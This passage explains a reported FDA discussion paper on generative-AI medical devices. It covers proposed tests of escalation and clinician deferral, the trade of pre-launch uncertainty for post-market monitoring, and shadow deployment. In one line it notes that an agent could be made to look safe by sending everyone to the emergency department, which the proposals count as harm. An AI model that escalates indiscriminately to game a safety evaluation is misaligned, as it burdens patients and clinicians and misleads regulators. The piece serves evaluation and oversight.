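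FDA may eventually ask for evidence about fallbacks more directly. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the tests it proposes, which include:

- how long the agent takes to escalate as a case develops
- whether it escalates too little or too much
- whether it recognises uncertainty and defers to a clinician
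- whether it asks suitable follow-up questions
- how it handles unit conversions and implausible values

Under the proposals, developers also couldn't make an agent look safe by having it send everyone to the emergency department, because that would count as harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make a specific recommendation any less directive. According to Innolitics, the consequences of a wrong answer may count as more serious when the software advises patients directly, because patients can't check its output.

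None of this is binding, because FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Comments were due by 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500.

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this trade. The trade makes sense for needless triggers, which staff will soon notice, but it is much riskier for missed emergencies, because patients would come to harm before the monitoring revealed the problem. Without follow-up, the monitoring might never reveal it.

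The paper's idea of a shadow deployment would avoid some of that risk. The agent processes real patients' messages, but its output stays hidden while staff care for the patients as usual. A developer can then compare the agent's decisions with what the staff did and what happened to the patients, including those the agent would not have escalated. But a hidden agent can't ask anyone a question, so the developer still needs conversations with real people to measure the agent's success after asking one.
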